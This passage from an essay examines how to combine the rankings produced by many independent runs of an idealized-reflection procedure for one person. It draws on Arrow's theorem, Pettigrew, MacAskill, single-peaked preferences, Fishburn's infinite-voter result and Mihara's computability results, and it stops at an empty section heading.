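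The rule's disadvantage is that a single disagreement leaves a pair unranked. The three endings in the earlier example, A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, satisfy value consistency, but they disagree about every pair, so the rule ranks nothing. The rule also becomes less useful as the number of runs grows. A person has only a few identities, but a designer can produce a thousand runs. An ending with a probability of 1 per cent is then almost certain to appear, and every pair it orders differently from the other endings is left unranked.

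### Selves at different times

A person's values may also conflict because they change during her life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

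Pettigrew finds non-dictatorship plausible for selves. If Aneri's present self dictated, she could never break free of her present values unless doing so happened to serve them. If a future self dictated, her present values would count for nothing. He wants her to weigh both, and proposes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)],

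where s is a way her life might go, P(s) is its probability by her present lights if she chooses a, Uᵢ is the utility function of her i-th self in that life, and the weights αᵢ add up to one.

Suppose conservation work has utility 8 for Aneri both now and later, and police work has utility 3 for her present self and 8.2 for the self she would become. With equal weights, police work scores 5.6 and conservation work scores 8. Police work wins only if her future self has more than about 96 per cent of the weight.

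In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post about the book on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew bases the weights on something like moral duties between selves. Aneri owes her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, and she may owe her past selves some if they made sacrifices for her. She may also favour her present self a little. None of these reasons applies to an ordinary run, which made no sacrifices and will not be affected by the result.

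The probabilities in Pettigrew's formula are a better model for runs than the weights are. Aneri's present and future selves belong to the same life, whereas two endings of Fred's reflection are alternatives, like two ways his life might go. The match is inexact because a possible future self in the formula evaluates only the life in which it exists, while every run evaluates all the options. But it suggests weighting endings by their probability alone, without also asking how much weight each one deserves.

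Pettigrew rejects independence for selves, mainly because orderings leave out the strength of preferences. Suppose three voters give A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. Three others give A utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and B utilities of 4, 10 and 4. In each group the first and third voters prefer A and the second prefers B, so a rule that uses only orderings and satisfies independence must rank A and B the same way in both groups. Averaging ranks A above B in the first group, by 7 to 3, and B above A in the second, by 6 to 4. It requires a common scale for the utilities. Pettigrew thinks such a scale is available for the selves of one person, though others doubt it.

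He also questions unanimity. Maura and Noni can stay at home or see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biopic or a political drama. Staying at home has utility 0 for both. Maura assigns utility 3 to the biopic and −5 to the drama, and is 75 per cent confident that the film is the biopic. Noni's utilities and probabilities are the reverse. Each therefore expects a utility of 1 from going. But their average utility is −1 for either film, so a rule that averages their utilities before applying any probabilities keeps them at home, even though both would prefer to go.

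They agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs about the film. Runs are less likely to agree for this kind of reason if the procedure gives them all the same factual knowledge. When everyone shares the same probabilities, averaging their utilities cannot overturn a unanimous preference.

### Moral theories weighted by credence

In his 2016 paper *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem*, William MacAskill treats moral theories as voters for a person who is unsure which theory is true. He weights each theory by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. For theories that only rank options, he recommends a weighted version of the Borda count, the points-by-rank method that the previous section applied to Fred's endings. If someone had credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three theories with the same rankings as those endings, the calculation would be identical and B would win.

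The numbers may nevertheless mean different things. MacAskill's approach fits well if Fred's ending depends on an unmeasured detail of his brain, because 0.40 is then also a degree of belief about where his reflection ends. If the ending depends on quantum chance instead, there is no correct ending to have a degree of belief about.

The weights also come from different sources. A person can adjust her credence in a theory by examining its arguments and implications, while a designer estimates the probability of an ending by counting runs.

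### Ideal selves who disagree

The closest precedent for aggregating runs comes from theories that define a person's good as what an idealized version of her would advise. The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that such theories produce too many voices, because a person's outlook changes over time and each stage has its own idealized version. In response, crazy88 and a co-author proposed a parliament in a LessWrong post. The system would simulate several versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and trade with one another.

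This parliament has two kinds of member. Versions of Fred extrapolated from different ages, such as twenty and fifty, differ in a known way, and someone might argue for giving one of them more weight. Versions that start from the same snapshot and differ only in their path are repeated runs of the same procedure, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The post leaves the voting procedure open, but it warns that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, members chosen at random might produce "a vote by the mad".

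A philosophical objection to this democratic approach is that it cuts people off from their own reasons. Fred could not do the calculation himself, and if someone told him the result, he might see no reason to care, since the ideal selves who voted for it might have done so for contradictory reasons. An AI system could do the calculation for him, but that would not make the result more persuasive.

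Alternatively, the actual Fred could choose which ideal self to follow. The chosen self would then act as a trustee, pursuing Fred's interests by its own judgment rather than simply carrying out his present wishes. One objection is that this returns the decision to the ill-informed person whose mistakes made idealization necessary. Defenders can reply that idealization has already removed the options that rest on mistakes, so Fred is free to choose among the rest.

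The chosen self is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. Suppose Fred has a fixed ranking of the possible endings and always follows his favourite of those that the runs produce. This rule works for every profile, returns an ordering and satisfies unanimity. It is also anonymous, because Fred ignores which run produced each ending. By Arrow's theorem, the rule must violate independence.

For example, suppose Fred prefers any ending with C at the top to any other. If run 1 ends in C over A over B and run 2 in B over A over C, he follows run 1, so A ranks above B. If run 1 ends in A over B over C and run 2 in C over B over A, he follows run 2, so B ranks above A. In both cases, run 1 ranks A above B and run 2 ranks B above A.

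Fred chooses by content, which runs acquire once they have finished, and ignores how often each ending occurs. With ten thousand runs, even an ending with a probability of one in a thousand is almost certain to be on his list, and he can choose it over an ending that occurs nine times in ten. That may be acceptable if every candidate is fully informed and coherent by definition. But a run has only been through a procedure that aims at full information and coherence, and a rare ending may be one in which the procedure went wrong.

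## Whether a rule for runs must handle every possible set of outputs

When Fred follows his favourite ending, he escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence. He could also escape it by giving up unrestricted domain. If some profiles can never occur, a rule need not handle them, so it may be able to satisfy all the other conditions.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because people choose a rule before they know the voters' preferences. The less they know, the more profiles the rule must handle. He accepted that knowledge can shrink the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dividing a pie among people who each care only about the size of their own piece, where the rule need not cover people who would rather have less. Serge Kolm offered a reason that applies even when the preferences are known. To justify a decision,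 one should be able to say what it would have been if the preferences had been different.

Both reasons also apply to runs. The designer does not know where Fred's reflection will end, and she runs the procedure to find out. She also has a separate reason to commit to a rule before seeing the outputs: otherwise she could pick whichever rule gave the result she wanted, just as she could repeat runs until one suited her.

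Fred is one man and the procedure is fixed, so there is only one run distribution, but ten runs today and ten tomorrow can produce different profiles from it. The designer also does not know the distribution in advance. The objection that a rule need not cope with the reflections of people who are not Fred therefore succeeds only if there are orderings the procedure could never produce for Fred, and the designer can tell which they are.

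### Scientific criteria as voters

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that no single formula for weighing them is correct. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated each criterion as a voter that ranks the rival theories. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable here, there are no acceptable formulas, whereas Kuhn thought there were many. Okasha wrote that unrestricted domain "seems unexceptionable" in this setting, but he allowed for an exception if two criteria were linked. For example, if simpler theories were always less accurate, one ranking would be the reverse of the other, and many combinations of rankings could not arise.

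In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) replied with a version of Hurley's point about criteria. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but nothing can change which is simpler, because a theory's simplicity is part of what the theory is. He built a small model with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles, but the model allows only 511 possible sets of data, so at most 511 profiles can occur, all with the same simplicity ranking.

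*On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha, 2015) largely accepts this but denies that it removes the threat. Arrow's impossibility result needs much less than an unrestricted domain and also holds on many smaller ones. The paper reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for the case where one criterion's ranking is fixed, the other's can vary freely, and neither allows ties. Some rules then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, but in any trio of theories, one criterion alone settles the ranking of at least one pair.

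Such a rule is easy to construct. Suppose simplicity always ranks A over B over C. The rule puts C last whatever the data show and ranks A and B by fit. Neither criterion is a dictator, because the rule goes against simplicity when B fits better than A, and against fit when C fits better than A or B. But the rule would keep C last even if C fitted the data far better than A and B, so escaping Arrow's theorem does not make a rule sensible.

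A run's ranking is more like a ranking by fit than one by simplicity, because the same run could have ranked the same options differently. All runs follow the same procedure from the same snapshot, so one cannot be fixed while another is free to vary. Because the runs are independent, they also lack the kind of link that Okasha described between simplicity and accuracy. Any run can produce any ordering that the procedure allows, whatever the other runs produce. The possible profiles are therefore all the ways of assigning one of these orderings to each run. If the procedure can produce every ordering, the domain is unrestricted.

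A wide domain can also be defended on practical grounds. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) wants scientists to grade theories instead of ranking them, but he faces the same objection about fixed criteria. He answers that people need one rule for many situations, even if the inputs in each situation could not have been different. A designer who serves thousands of people also needs one rule, since an ordering that is impossible for Fred may be common for Ann.

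Morreau warned that this kind of argument can tacitly make independence a much stronger condition. If the variety comes from using one rule on different sets of theories, A and B stand for different theories on different occasions, so independence requires the rule to treat different pairs of theories alike. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule to different people who face the same options, because A and B then keep their meaning.

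### When only some endings are possible

Suppose the designer knows that Fred's reflection can end only in the three orderings from the earlier example: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. There is then a rule that satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, and anonymity too, even though these orderings make pairwise majority cycle.

She carries out 101 runs and starts from three provisional verdicts: A above B, B above C, and C above A. She reverses a verdict if at least 34 runs disagree with it. Each ending disagrees with exactly one verdict, so the runs divide into three groups, each opposed to a different verdict. At least one group has 34 or more runs, since three groups of 33 would make only 99. The three groups cannot all have 34 or more, since that would take at least 102 runs. She therefore always reverses one or two verdicts, which avoids a cycle because a cycle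 results only from reversing none or all three.

The rule satisfies unanimity, because it keeps any verdict that every run supports and rejects any that every run opposes. It also satisfies independence, because each comparison depends only on how the runs rank that pair. It is anonymous because it only counts runs. If the three endings occur 40, 36 and 25 times, the result is B over A over C. This avoids the cycle, but it means ranking B above A even though 65 of the 101 runs rank A above B.

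A single unexpected run can also make the rule fail. Suppose the three expected endings occur 34, 33 and 33 times, and one more run ends in C over B over A. That run contradicts the first two verdicts, so 34 runs now contradict each of the three. The designer reverses all three verdicts, and the result is a cycle. She therefore needs to know that the fourth ending is impossible, and repeated runs cannot prove this. An ending with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

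### Theorems about a single profile

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a more radical objection to Arrow. He argued that a society has only one set of actual preferences, so it needs a social ordering for that set alone. The argument suits runs well, because once all the runs have finished, the designer has only one profile.

Several economists answered Samuelson in the late 1970s and early 1980s by proving versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. Feldman and Serrano give a particularly short version for two voters in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. Arrow's independence condition compares profiles, so it has no content when there is only one. Feldman and Serrano replace it with *neutrality*, which requires the overall ordering to treat two pairs of options alike if the voters divide over them in the same way. They also strengthen unanimity so that one option beats another if at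 least one voter prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

The profile must also contain enough disagreement. Their condition, *simple diversity*, requires three options such that both voters prefer the first to the second but disagree about how each of those two compares with the third. Any two different endings from the earlier example satisfy it. If run 1 ends in A over B over C and run 2 in C over A over B, both rank A above B but disagree about A and C and about B and C.

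The proof first shows that if the overall ordering matches run 1 on one pair where runs 1 and 2 disagree, run 1 is a dictator in this profile. By neutrality, the ordering also matches run 1 on every other pair where they disagree. Where run 1 has a strict preference that run 2 does not oppose, the stronger unanimity condition requires the ordering to match that preference.

The remaining step is to show that some run must win a disagreement. Both runs rank A above B, so the overall ordering does too. If it also ranks A above C, run 1 has won a disagreement, and if it ranks C above A, run 2 has. If it ranks A and C equally, it must rank C above B because it ranks A above B, so run 2 wins the disagreement about B and C. One run therefore wins a disagreement in every case, which makes it a dictator.

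The theorem excludes compromises, including the obvious one here, A over C over B, which follows run 1 on A against C and run 2 on B against C. The Borda count chooses this ranking, with three points for A, two for C and one for B. The reason for treating the two pairs differently is that run 2 puts C one place above A but two places above B. Neutrality does not let the designer use this information within the profile.

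Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about chocolates. Two people both like chocolate, and the first has all 100 pieces. An observer thinks it would be better to give one piece to the second person. The first person opposes this and the second favors it. They would disagree in the same way about any other transfer to the second person, so by neutrality the observer must approve of every such transfer, until the second person has everything. Feldman and Serrano reply that the observer could have ranked the first two divisions equally. They add that many familiar methods are neutral, including majority voting.

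Neutrality therefore assumes more than Arrow's independence does. Independence requires only that the rule treat the same pair consistently when other preferences change. It allows the rule to set different standards for different pairs, as the rule with the threshold of 34 runs does. A designer might also want to require more agreement before an irreversible option beats a reversible one, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's asymmetry between "do this" and "don't do that". That requirement would violate neutrality but not independence.

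For more than two voters, Feldman and Serrano need stronger assumptions. In one of their examples, three people rank four options, simple diversity holds, and majority voting still returns an ordering without a dictator. To restore the impossibility, they extend neutrality so that additional support never harms an option, and they require more disagreement. Their proof takes the smallest group whose shared preferences always prevail in the profile. If the group has two or more members, the new diversity condition supplies three options that divide it, and whichever way the overall ordering goes, a smaller part of the group prevails against everyone else. This part then always prevails, by extended neutrality, which contradicts the choice of the smallest group. The group therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

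The conclusion is also less alarming than it sounds because, as Hylland pointed out, a dictator in a single profile may just have been on the winning side. Feldman and Serrano accept this but answer that a dictator who is harmless in one profile would be objectionable in others. Their answer is fair, but it relies on what would happen under other preferences, which Samuelson had called irrelevant. A designer who shares Samuelson's view can accept their theorem without minding that the combined ordering matches one run. If she does object to the match, she can reject neutrality.

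### Profiles that almost never occur

Most realistic procedures probably fall between the extremes, with some orderings likely and others barely possible. Suppose every ordering has probability at least p. Since the runs are independent, any profile of n runs has probability at least pⁿ. With p = 0.01 and ten runs, the least likely profile might occur only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But every profile can still occur, so no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions on the profiles the procedure might produce.

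With many runs, however, nearly all the profiles that occur are similar. Let q be the probability that a run ranks A above B. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the share of n runs that do so differs from q by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 10,000 runs and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻²².

This can make failures of a rule very rare. Suppose the three endings have probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 instead of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The probability of a majority cycle is then 13.5 per cent with three runs, about 2 per cent with 101, and less than one in a billion with 1,001. With the original probabilities, more runs made a cycle more likely. Many runs therefore protect the designer from unlucky samples but not from a distribution that itself produces a cycle, and she does not know beforehand which kind of distribution Fred has.

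Suppose his distribution is of the favourable kind. The designer could use pairwise majority and declare all three options level if a cycle appears. This completed rule violates independence, since A and B might come out level in one profile although A beats B in another where the same runs prefer A. Arrow's conditions treat one such violation as seriously as a billion, because they apply to every profile without regard to its probability. (Quantitative versions of the theorem ask how often a rule must fail, for example when all orderings are equally likely.)

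For runs, it makes more sense to weigh a failure by its probability and the harm it would do. Treating runs inconsistently in a profile that practically never occurs does not wrong the runs, but Fred would have a complaint if the system did something terrible in that profile, so the designer should make sure that the fallback is safe. She also has to be sure that the runs are independent, because someone who can choose the random seeds or tamper with the outputs can look for exactly the profiles on which the rule fails, however improbable they are under honest sampling.

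### Endings along a line

The best-known way to avoid majority cycles is to restrict the orderings. Binder's value consistency does this by limiting which orderings can occur together. *Single-peakedness* instead requires voters to judge the options along a common line. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose Fred is deciding whether to give away none, a tenth or half of his income. If a run produces a single-peaked ordering, it may rank any of the three first, but it never ranks a tenth, the middle option, last.

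Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always returns an ordering if the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Suppose there are no ties and the runs are lined up by their favourite options. The middle run's favourite then beats every other option, because the middle run and every run before it prefer it to any option on its right, the middle run and every run after it prefer it to any option on its left, and each of these groups is more than half of the runs. The same argument works if we remove some of the options, so every trio contains an option that beats the other two, and a cycle is impossible.

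With an even number of runs, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive even when every ordering is single-peaked. Suppose run 1 ends in C over A over B and run 2 in B over C over A. Both orderings are single-peaked on a line with C in the middle. A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. The designer can avoid this by using an odd number of runs. That wouldn't fix the earlier example, because each of the three options comes last in one of the runs, so none of them can be the middle option.

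Single-peakedness is a severe restriction when there are many options. Of the 120 strict orderings of five options, only 16 are single-peaked along a given line. With ten options, only 512 of more than 3.6 million are. A procedure could guarantee single-peakedness only if every run ranked the options by their position on the same dimension, and the runs differed only in which point they ranked highest.

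That is hard to combine with open-ended reflection, which may lead Fred to notice new dimensions. In one run, he might conclude that giving a tenth is a way of buying a clear conscience, and that giving nothing is more honest. If he also thinks giving half is best, he ranks the middle option last. The designer could discard such outputs, but she would then be excluding a moral view because it is inconvenient for her rule.

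Work from 2013 by Christian List and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provides some evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this structure. But independent runs can't come to agree on what an issue is about, as people who deliberate together can, because the runs exchange no information. Any common structure would have to come from Fred himself or from the information that the procedure gives to every run.

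Majority rule can still produce an ordering when some runs are not single-peaked. Suppose 950 of 1,001 runs are single-peaked and, for each pair of options, at least 501 of those 950 rank the two the same way. The other 51 runs cannot reverse the majority ranking of any pair, whatever they contain. The designer can check whether this holds after the runs finish, but she should decide beforehand what the system will do if it doesn't.

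## Infinitely many runs: Fishburn's theorem and the invisible dictator

The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on a first voter whose move takes an option from the bottom of the overall ordering to the top. If the list of voters is infinite, there may be no such voter, because the option might still be last after any finite number of moves. In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that the theorem itself fails when there are infinitely many voters. With a finite set of three or more options, some aggregation rule then satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship together.

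The result may be older. Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, reports that Julian Blau apparently knew it in 1960 but never published his proof. The evidence comes from Fishburn's 1987 monograph *Interprofile Conditions and Impossibility*.

### Possible runs as voters

Nobody can carry out infinitely many runs, so the theorem can only be relevant to runs that *could* occur. The economist H. Reiju Mihara built a similar infinite population out of finitely many people. In an example from Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* (1997), a regulator has to choose a policy for a new medicine, such as selling it on prescription or allowing only experiments on animals. The experts can't give definite opinions, because nobody yet knows what further research would produce or how many deaths a permissive policy would cause. Each expert therefore gives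 a ranking for every possible state of the world, and the rule treats each combination of an expert and a state as a separate voter. Mihara considers it an advantage that the experts need not estimate the probabilities of the states.

This model suits runs well. Fred replaces the experts, and a "state" is one way his reflection might go, given a particular random seed, order of arguments and value for any unmeasured detail of his brain. The designer can then ask for a rule that combines all the possible runs, including those she will never carry out.

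Whether there are infinitely many possible runs depends on the procedure. If its only source of variation is a seed of 256 binary digits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible runs, and Arrow's theorem applies to them just as it does to three. Infinitely many runs would require, for example, that a run can keep drawing random numbers without limit or that the reflection has no maximum length. Suppose there are infinitely many, and the designer numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

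### From Arrow's conditions to an ultrafilter

Fishburn's proof used probability measures that give every set of voters a value of either 0 or 1. The version now in general use comes from Kirman and Sondermann's *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), which studies decisive coalitions, the sets of voters whose shared strict preference always becomes the overall preference. Kirman and Sondermann credit Don Brown with observing that Fishburn's measures define free ultrafilters, and add that Fishburn observed this too.

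Take any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence. Call a set of runs *large* if it is a decisive coalition and *small* if it is not. The large sets then obey four laws:

- The set of all runs is large, and the empty set is small.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- If two sets are large, so is their overlap, the set of runs that belong to both.
- Of any set and its complement (all the other runs), exactly one is large.

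A collection of sets that obeys these laws is an *ultrafilter*. The simplest example calls a set large whenever it contains run 7.

The proof, which Eastaugh gives in full, first shows that if a set of runs wins once against all the others, it wins whenever its members agree on how to rank a pair of options. Suppose that in some profile every run in the set ranks A above B, every other run ranks B above A, and A beats B. By independence, A also beats B in every other profile that divides the runs this way. To extend this to A and C, let the set's members rank A over B over C while all the other runs rank B over C over A. A beats B as before, and B beats C by unanimity, so A beats C, although only the set's members rank A above C. Similar steps extend the result to every pair of options and remove the assumption that all the other runs disagree with the set.

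The first law follows from unanimity. For the second, let the members of a large set rank A over B over C. Let some additional runs rank B over A over C, and the remaining runs B over C over A. A beats B because the large set ranks A above B, and B beats C by unanimity, so A beats C. The runs that rank A above C are exactly the original set and its additions. The enlarged set has therefore won once, so it is large.

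The third law needs a profile with four groups. Let S and T be two large sets:

| Runs | Ordering |
|---|---|
| In both S and T | A over B over C |
| Only in S | B over C over A |
| Only in T | C over A over B |
| In neither | C over B over A |

All the runs in S rank B above C, so B beats C. All the runs in T rank A above B, so A beats B. By transitivity A beats C. Only the runs in the overlap of S and T rank A above C, so the collective ranking follows them over all the other runs, and the overlap is therefore large.

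For the fourth law, suppose every member of a set ranks A over B over C, and every member of its complement ranks C over A over B. All of them rank A above B, so A beats B. If A also beats C, the set has won a disagreement and is large. Otherwise, C ranks at least level with A and therefore beats B, so the complement has won a disagreement and is large. The two cannot both be large, because their overlap is empty.

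Arrow's theorem follows because whenever a large set with at least two members is split into two parts, one part is large. If the first part is small, its complement is large. The second part is the overlap of that complement with the original set, so it is large too. If the number of runs is finite, repeatedly splitting the large part ends with a large set that contains a single run, and this run is a dictator.

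With infinitely many runs, the splitting need not end. An ultrafilter is *free* if no single run forms a large set. In a free ultrafilter, every finite set is small, because repeatedly splitting a large finite set would eventually give a large set with one member. By the fourth law, every set that leaves out only finitely many runs is therefore large.

A free ultrafilter also provides a rule, under which A ranks at least as high as B overall whenever a large set of runs ranks it at least as high. The overall ranking is complete by the fourth law and transitive by the third, because the runs common to two large sets also form a large set. Unanimity holds because the set of all runs is large, and independence holds because the comparison between two options depends only on how the runs rank those two. There is no dictator, since any run that disagrees with all the others loses.

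It remains to show that free ultrafilters exist. We can start by calling a set of runs large if it leaves out only finitely many runs, but this doesn't settle whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered runs are large, so we have to choose. If we choose the even numbers, we must then choose between the multiples of four and the other even numbers, and so on for every set of numbers, without ever contradicting an earlier choice. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many arbitrary choices at once, guarantees that this is possible. Eastaugh notes that the usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that free ultrafilters exist without some such principle, although the full axiom of choice is stronger than necessary. Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter.

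### Three orderings that repeat forever

Suppose the possible runs cycle through the three orderings from the earlier example, so that a run's ordering depends on the remainder when its number is divided by 3.

| Runs | Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | A over B over C | A | B | A |
| 2, 5, 8, … | B over C over A | B | B | C |
| 3, 6, 9, … | C over A over B | A | C | C |

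Among the first 300 runs, or the first 3 million, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A free ultrafilter breaks this cycle because exactly one of the three classes is large. No two can both be large, since they have no runs in common. If the first two are small, their complements are large, and so is the overlap of those complements, which is the third class.

If the large class is runs 2, 5, 8 and so on, the overall ordering is B over C over A. B beats A even though about two thirds of the runs in any long initial stretch prefer A. There is no cycle, because the same class decides every comparison.

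Arrow's conditions do not determine which class this is. Each of the three classes is large under some free ultrafilter, and all of these ultrafilters give rules that satisfy the conditions. Eastaugh observes that there seems to be no reason to call an infinite set the majority when its complement is equally numerous. The clear majorities are the sets that leave out only finitely many runs, and they decide under every non-dictatorial rule that satisfies unanimity and independence. Beyond that, the choice is arbitrary. If the runs were split into a thousand classes instead of three, a class containing one run in a thousand would decide the outcome.

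The result also depends on the numbering. If runs 1 and 2 swap orderings, as do runs 4 and 5, runs 7 and 8, and so on, each ordering is as common as before. But runs 2, 5, 8, … now rank A over B over C, so the overall ordering changes. Swaps among finitely many runs never change it, but the rule still violates full anonymity, which forbids any dependence on which run has which ordering. For independent runs, anonymity is better justified than non-dictatorship, so it is the wrong condition to give up.

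Suppose Fred's reflection is run independently infinitely many times, and each run has only two possible endings, A above B or B above A, which are equally likely. The probability that the rule ranks A above B is then undefined. Changing finitely many runs never affects the rule's result, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law this probability must be 0 or 1 if it exists. But swapping the two endings in every run reverses the result without changing the probability distribution over series, so the probability would also have to be one half, which is a contradiction. A designer who follows only run 7 can tell Fred that each ranking has a probability of one half.

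### A dictator who is not on the list

Kirman and Sondermann doubted that rules of this kind escape dictatorship, and described them as having an "invisible dictator". As Mihara (1999) explains in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, the objection is that arbitrarily small, though still infinite, coalitions can dictate the outcome. Any large set splits into two parts, one of which is large, and that part can be split again, so the sets keep shrinking but never reach a single run.

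Mathematicians can supply the missing run by adding ideal members to the list 1, 2, 3, …, one for each free ultrafilter, much as we can add 0 to the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … as its limit. Each ideal run has whatever ordering a large set of ordinary runs shares. There is exactly one such ordering, because a finite set of options has only finitely many orderings. The rule from the proof then copies its ideal run in every profile, just as an ordinary dictatorship might copy run 7.

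If all the runs from some point on end in the same ordering, every ideal run has that ordering too. If the outputs never settle, as in the rotating example, the ideal runs differ, and choosing a rule means choosing which ideal run to follow. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) uses limits in a similar way but replaces Arrow's independence with continuity, which requires, roughly, that small changes in preferences not make the result jump. Its rule selects a point around which the preferences accumulate, and a free ultrafilter allows this selection to be continuous.

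If the voters were people, no citizen would rule the others, since an invisible dictator is not a citizen, but some small groups would always get their way, and everyone outside them could complain. This complaint does not apply to runs. Mihara makes a similar point about his own voters, who are people in particular states of the world. He argues that a good decision need not reflect almost all "individuals" if an individual is not a human being. He adds that a rule with an invisible dictator may just leave out unlikely states, and suggests that it could be one component of a more attractive rule.

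The point about human beings carries over to runs, but the point about unlikely states does not. Suppose the possible runs 1, 2, 3, … have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten have a combined probability of more than 99.9 per cent. But any finite set is small under a free ultrafilter, so whenever the remaining runs agree, the rule follows them even if the first ten all disagree. The same happens whenever the probabilities of the numbered runs add up to one, because finitely many runs then have nearly all of the probability. The rule therefore leaves out the likely runs. Fred would object that an ordering he would almost certainly never reach may govern his life, which is a serious complaint even though nobody is dominating anyone.

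The ideal run is more appealing if the numbering means something. Suppose run 1 simulates one year of reflection, run 2 simulates two years, and so on, and Fred's ranking eventually stops changing. All the ideal runs then hold the ranking he settles on, and there is a good case for following it. But this case relies on the ordinary idea of a view that eventually stops changing, which the designer can define without a free ultrafilter. If Fred never settles, the free ultrafilter still produces a ranking, which hides the fact that he hasn't settled.

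### What it takes to have such a rule

A proof that a rule exists is of little use to a designer who can't compute what the rule recommends. Mihara also insists on computability because an algorithm gives the same result whoever carries it out, which leaves no room for the authority's personal judgment. He therefore considers only profiles that a computer program can describe. For each pair of options, there must be a program that takes any voter's number and computes which option that voter prefers, or whether the voter is indifferent.

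Runs can easily satisfy this restriction. If the seed determines each run, and every run eventually finishes, the procedure's own code is such a program. The designer can enter any seed and see how that run ranks A and B, so the code is a finite description of the whole infinite profile.

Mihara then asked for an algorithm that takes a description of this kind and works out which option the rule ranks higher. He proved that any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and has such an algorithm for every pair of options is dictatorial.

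The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. For any program, suppose run n ranks A above B if the program stops within n steps, and B above A otherwise. Each run's ranking can be computed by executing the program for n steps. If the program stops after 5,000 steps, every run from 5,000 onwards ranks A above B. Only finitely many runs disagree, so a non-dictatorial rule must put A first. If the program never stops, every run ranks B above A, so the rule must put B first. An algorithm that computed the rule's ranking would therefore solve the halting problem.

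If run 7 is the dictator, the difficulty disappears, because the algorithm only has to look at run 7. But not every dictatorial rule is computable. Mihara gives an example in which the rule uses a free ultrafilter whenever the dictator is indifferent. In 1988, Alain Lewis showed something weaker than Mihara's result, namely that a computable rule has a "dictator" in each profile, possibly a different one each time.

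In a later paper, Mihara constructs a specific non-dictatorial rule using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. This oracle determines whether a given program generates a finite list of numbers. The construction goes through all the sets of voters whose membership a program can decide. It accepts a set as large if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to all the sets accepted so far, and rejects it otherwise. The rule ranks A above B if the set of voters who prefer A to B was accepted.

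In the rotating example, if the class 3, 6, 9, … is first in the list, the construction accepts it and later rejects the other two classes, so C over A over B wins. If a different class is first, a different ordering wins. Mihara hoped to make the invisible dictator more visible, and in a sense he did, because we can now see that the outcome depends on the order in which someone listed the sets. He also warns that the rule is not computable in the ordinary sense. The result only shows how hard the problem is compared with others in the theory of algorithms, and it leaves open whether an oracle for the halting problem would be enough to compute the rule.

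Eastaugh approaches the question through reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that classifies theorems by the axioms needed to prove them. It starts from a weak theory that corresponds roughly to computable mathematics, then looks for the additional axiom to which a theorem is equivalent. The weak theory is enough to prove Arrow's theorem, but Fishburn's theorem needs an additional axiom even for *countable societies*, in which one can number the voters, the coalitions under consideration and the profiles as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

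For these societies, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to *arithmetical comprehension*. This axiom guarantees a set for every property of numbers definable by referring only to numbers, such as being the code number of a program that eventually stops. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, has the same strength. Arithmetical comprehension is far weaker than the axiom of choice, so choice is needed because the rule must handle every set of runs. But a smaller domain doesn't generally make the rule computable. Eastaugh describes a countable society that a computer can specify completely, but any non-dictatorial rule for it would solve the halting problem.

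One exception is when the rule only has to consider coalitions that are finite or that leave out finitely many voters. There is then just one free ultrafilter, and its rule is computable: it follows all but finitely many of the voters. This covers the case in which Fred's reflection settles as the runs get longer. It does not cover an endless series of independent runs, because any ending with a positive probability will almost certainly occur infinitely often. If two such endings disagree about A and B, infinitely many runs favor each side, and the rule gives no answer.

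### Stopping after finitely many runs

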